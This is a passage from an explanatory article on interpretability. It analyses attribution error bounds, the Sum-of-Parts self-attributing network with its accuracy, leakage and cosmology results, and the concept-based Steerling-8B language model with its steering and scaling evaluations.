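because the three quantities inside the bars add up to 1. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 have a total error of 1, and so do two scores of 0. No pair of scores can do better. If the two features form one group with a score of 1, the total error is 0, because the group's score counts only when both members are present.

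You and colleagues prove that some set of scores keeps the total of this particular error at 1 or less, however many features the product has. They therefore study two harder cases: inserting features into a sum of two products that share some factors, and deleting features from a single product. For both, they prove that a solution to a related optimisation problem gives a lower bound on the total error. They calculate these bounds for up to 20 features and conjecture that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features.

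For deletion, a short calculation that isn't in the paper confirms the conjecture. When a product has an even number of features d, all equal to 1, the best scores are 2/d each, and the smallest possible total deletion error is

C(d, d/2) − 1

where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the features. This is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for 20. But the number of possible deletions doubles with each extra feature, so the average error per deletion falls, from 0.25 for two features to about 0.18 for 20. The exponential growth sounds more alarming than it is.

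These results also concern the scores, and a network can have bad scores but perfect predictions. Because the definition lets each weight depend on the whole input, a network with single-feature groups could compute x₁x₂ exactly by using x₂ as the weight on x₁ and giving x₂ no term of its own. All the credit would then go to x₁. A neural additive model can't do this, because each of its terms depends on only one feature. The interaction between the two features is therefore 0 in any such model but 1 in the product, so the model must get at least one of the four combinations of 0 and 1 wrong.

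You et al. prove that a self-attributing network can reach zero insertion and deletion error for any polynomial, which is a sum of products, with one group for each distinct set of features that the polynomial multiplies together. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the groups are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}.

For features that are either present or absent, the scores that give zero error are the Harsanyi dividends from the section on interactions. The theorem therefore guarantees a short explanation only if few dividends are nonzero. In the earlier example of ten sentences that state the same fact, a network would need 1,023 groups to reach zero error. The theorem also doesn't show how a network could find the right groups.

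### How Sum-of-Parts works

Sum-of-Parts, which You and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, learns the groups from data. It converts an existing network, called the backbone, into a self-attributing one:

1. **The group generator proposes groups.** A copy of the backbone's earlier layers describes each image patch or word in its context. An attention layer, which rates how relevant the features are to one another, then produces up to 20 sets of ratings. Each group consists of the top 20% of features in one set.
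2. **The frozen backbone makes a prediction from each group.** It sees only that group's features, with everything else set to 0. Its weights never change.
3. **The group selector weights the predictions.** It compares the backbone's internal summary of each group with the pattern for the class in question. The weights are never negative, they add up to 1, and many are exactly 0.
4. **The network adds up the weighted predictions.**

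Training adjusts the generator and the selector to make the final prediction correct, without needing labels for the groups. Each input gets its own groups, which can overlap.

The groups have sharp boundaries because, if the generator only dimmed the other patches, the backbone could still use them, and the prediction would depend on features outside the group. But a sharp cut-off also blocks the gradients that training needs. To let the generator learn, You and colleagues multiply each group's prediction during training by the difference between the attention on the chosen features and the attention on the rest.

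Setting the rest of the image to 0 could cause missingness bias. In reply, You and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues' finding that vision transformers cope well with missing patches. Their own image classifier is a transformer, but their cosmology network isn't.

### What it costs in accuracy

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested Sum-of-Parts on three tasks. The first uses ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects. In CosmoGrid, the network predicts two properties of a simulated universe from a map of its matter. In MultiRC, it reads a passage and decides whether an answer to a question about the passage is correct. For comparison, they also turned post hoc methods into predictors by giving the backbone only the 20% of features with the highest scores.

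| Method | ImageNet-S (error rate) | CosmoGrid (mean squared error) | MultiRC (error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.318 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.025 | 0.366 |
| SHAP, top 20% | 0.306 | 0.028 | 0.455 |
| RISE, top 20% | 0.732 | 0.036 | 0.366 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | – | – |
| FRESH | 0.537 | – | 0.386 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the self-attributing methods on the first two tasks and tied with RISE on the third. But compared with the backbone, it made nearly three times as many mistakes on photographs and had nearly three times the squared error on the maps. The increase in error on text was much smaller. A hospital using such a network for diagnosis would have to decide whether the explanation is worth the extra errors.

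The comparison with the other methods favours Sum-of-Parts in two ways. FRESH normally trains a new network on the selected features, but the photograph test used the original backbone without retraining. Sum-of-Parts can also combine up to 20 groups, while each converted method uses only one, so it may use more of the image. You and colleagues report that five groups work about as well as 20, but that two groups raise the error rate by six percentage points. That suggests an error rate of about 33% with two groups, slightly worse than SHAP with one.

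Every prediction with 20 groups takes 20 runs of the backbone. With five groups, the cost would be about a quarter of that.

### Do the groups give away the answer?

Because the group generator receives the whole image, it could recognise a heron and encode that answer in the shape of the groups. The backbone's predictions from the visible patches would then be a poor explanation of the output.

The earlier test of guessing a photograph's category from the masks alone can check for this. You et al. ran it with three kinds of classifier. With the groups from Sum-of-Parts, a convolutional network was right 0.10% of the time, the chance rate, and a vision transformer did no better.

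A linear classifier reached 2.62% accuracy, which is low but 26 times the chance rate, so the groups carry a little information about the category. The other two results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a classifier can fail to detect leaked information. For example, the transformer scored only 0.16% on the same rival groups that the convolutional network classified with 13.4% accuracy.

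The test also can't show how the generator chose the groups. The generator might recognise the heron first and then select the patches that best support that answer. Herons appear in different places in different photographs, so the shape of the group wouldn't necessarily reveal the category.

### Finding faults and studying the universe

Weiqiu You and colleagues then used the groups to check whether the network relied on the background. When Sum-of-Parts classified a photograph correctly, objects made up 64.9% of its groups on average, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that using the object helps the network get the answer right.

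That is plausible, but small objects could produce the same difference. They are harder to recognise, and they fill less of any group that covers a fifth of the picture. Comparing photographs with objects of the same size would help separate the two explanations, and replacing the background would test the suspicion directly. An engineer also couldn't tell from a gap of 7.6 points which shortcut, if any, to fix. The other methods showed the same pattern.

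Astronomers can map matter in the universe from the way its gravity distorts images of distant galaxies. They want to use these maps to infer Ωm, the average density of matter, and σ8, which describes how unevenly matter is distributed. Neural networks can estimate both from simulated maps, but cosmologists don't know which structures in the maps the estimates depend on.

You and colleagues looked at voids, which are large regions with less matter than average, and clusters, which are small regions with a great deal. These were the average weights on the groups that contained them:

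| Structure | Weight for Ωm | Weight for σ8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voids | 50.7% | 41.5% |
| Clusters | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Voids and clusters both had more weight for Ωm than for σ8. Many voids had a weight of 100%, so a single group determined the whole estimate. Most clusters shared the weight with other groups. An earlier study had also found that voids mattered most in maps with little noise.

The labels are fairly loose. A group counted as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels were extremely dense, so nearly all of the group could be something else. You et al. point out that voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, which may partly explain the voids' importance. They also note that real maps contain noise and measurement errors. The results describe how Sum-of-Parts makes its estimates, but the original network is much more accurate and may use the maps differently.

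### What the exact sum guarantees

You and colleagues call the explanations of self-attributing networks faithful by construction. The contributions add up exactly to the output, which no post hoc method they tested achieved. Their test puts post hoc methods at a disadvantage because it compares the sum of the scores with the whole prediction. Complete scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output, so even exact scores would fail unless the reference output happened to be 0.

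A network's contributions can also add up exactly to its output without explaining how it works. For example, an ordinary network meets the definition of a self-attributing network if the whole image is treated as one group with a weight of 1. That group's contribution then equals the output exactly. Sum-of-Parts is more informative because each group is small and the backbone gets no input from outside it.

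Within each group, the backbone is as opaque as before. A photograph in the ImageNet-S test has 196 patches, so a group contains about 39. If one group includes both the heron's head and some reeds, its contribution doesn't show which of them the backbone used, or whether it needed both. An analyst would have to apply a post hoc method to that group to find out.

The weights cause a different difficulty, because the selector sets them by comparing the groups with one another. Here is an invented example in which the selector rates the bird, reeds and water at 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. To turn the ratings into weights, it subtracts the same amount from each and replaces negative results with 0, choosing the amount so that the weights add up to 1. If the bird's group disappears, the remaining ratings produce new weights:

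| Group | Backbone's output | Weight | Contribution | Weight without the bird | Contribution without the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Reeds | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.7 |

The bird contributed 3.0, but removing its group lowers the output by only 1.8. The water contributed nothing before and now contributes 0.3. Removing the bird from the photograph itself could change the result again, because the generator might choose new groups. You et al. saw a similar effect when they deleted features and other groups compensated for the missing information. So even with a self-attributing network, measuring the effect of removing a group requires removing it and running the network again.

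### Building interpretability into a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a much larger network, Steerling-8B. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which developed the model. One of them, Julius Adebayo, also led the sanity checks and debugging experiments described in earlier sections.

Madsen and colleagues object to post hoc methods on the grounds that ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to make later explanations valid. A classifier may detect a concept in a network's internal activity even if the network never uses that concept, and sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can find different features. They also raise the problems covered earlier with gradients, masking and equally accurate networks.

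Missingness bias, in particular, supports this argument. But a post hoc explanation can be correct without a guarantee, and Madsen and colleagues accept that post hoc methods can succeed in principle.

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. During training, the developers hid random words and the network learned to fill them in. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several at once. Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the network's internal state into three parts:

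internal state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

There are more than 33,000 known concepts, each with a name and a description. To create them, the developers used language models to tag millions of documents, grouped similar tags, and trained another network to label the training text. The main network learns three times as many unknown concepts by itself, and these have no names. The residual is whatever the known and unknown concepts don't capture.

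Steerling-8B offers three kinds of attribution:

- **Concepts.** The output layer is linear, so the raw score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual.
- **Input words.** Integrated gradients measures the influence of each word in the prompt, with the mask token as the reference.
- **Training data.** A search finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that these passages caused it.

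Steerling-8B isn't a self-attributing network in the sense used above, because its concept terms can depend on the whole text so far. The exact sum is over concepts, and attribution to words still relies on a post hoc method. The mask token is a better reference than a blank because it appeared constantly in the network's training. Training used only the mask and real words, not blends such as 40% "cat" and 60% mask, although Madsen and colleagues say it covered these intermediate states too.

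### How much do the concepts explain?

The residual is defined as the internal state minus the two concept parts, so the three always add up to the original state, even if the concepts are random. The exact sum therefore does not show that the concepts are useful. To make them useful, training rewards correct concept labels, penalises overlap between known and unknown concepts, and sometimes drops the residual.

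In Steerling-8B, known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to the output. Because this figure includes unknown concepts, it can be high even when named concepts explain little of the output. Suppose, in an invented example, that a word's raw score of 5.0 consists of 1.0 from known concepts, 3.4 from unknown ones and 0.6 from the residual. The concept share would be 88%, but named concepts would explain only 20% of the score. Removing the residual would raise the concept share to 100% by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this, but kept the residual because the network performed noticeably worse without it.

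A concept's name may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its numerical contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what influenced the output.

They tested the names by showing people lists of words typical of each concept in the training text. In 55% of responses, people thought the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names suit the word lists, but it doesn't test what the concepts do inside Steerling-8B.

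A steering test comes closer to that. The developers took a version from late in the main training run and pushed its internal state towards each of 72 concepts as it wrote. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
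| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering greatly increased the presence of the named concepts, so the names must be at least roughly right on average. But it also made the writing worse, and asking for the concept in the prompt got a better combined score.

### What it costs to build in concepts

The developers trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't show how much the concept module lowers performance, because the other models also differ in their data and design.

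Smaller experiments compared networks with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as networks scale up. In their fits for ordinary next-word models, error fell slightly faster with the module than without it, but they acknowledge a bias in this comparison. The module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a network with 10 million, but only 4% in one with 8 billion. The smallest networks therefore do unusually badly, which makes the improvement with size look steeper.

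The fits predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation. However, this shows only that the performance of networks with the module is predictable. Measuring how much the module worsens performance requires comparing them with matching networks without it.

Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computation. In the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, however, the overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had already started to decline, and it fell by about a quarter from its peak. The developers mainly blame a training schedule that eventually hid about 80% of the words.

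These are all the developer's own results. An independent team could directly measure how much the concept module reduces performance by training two networks of this size on the same data, one with the module and one without. The team could also look for hidden meanings in the "sports" concept by changing it in sentences unrelated to sport and checking whether the network becomes more likely to write "he" or "she".
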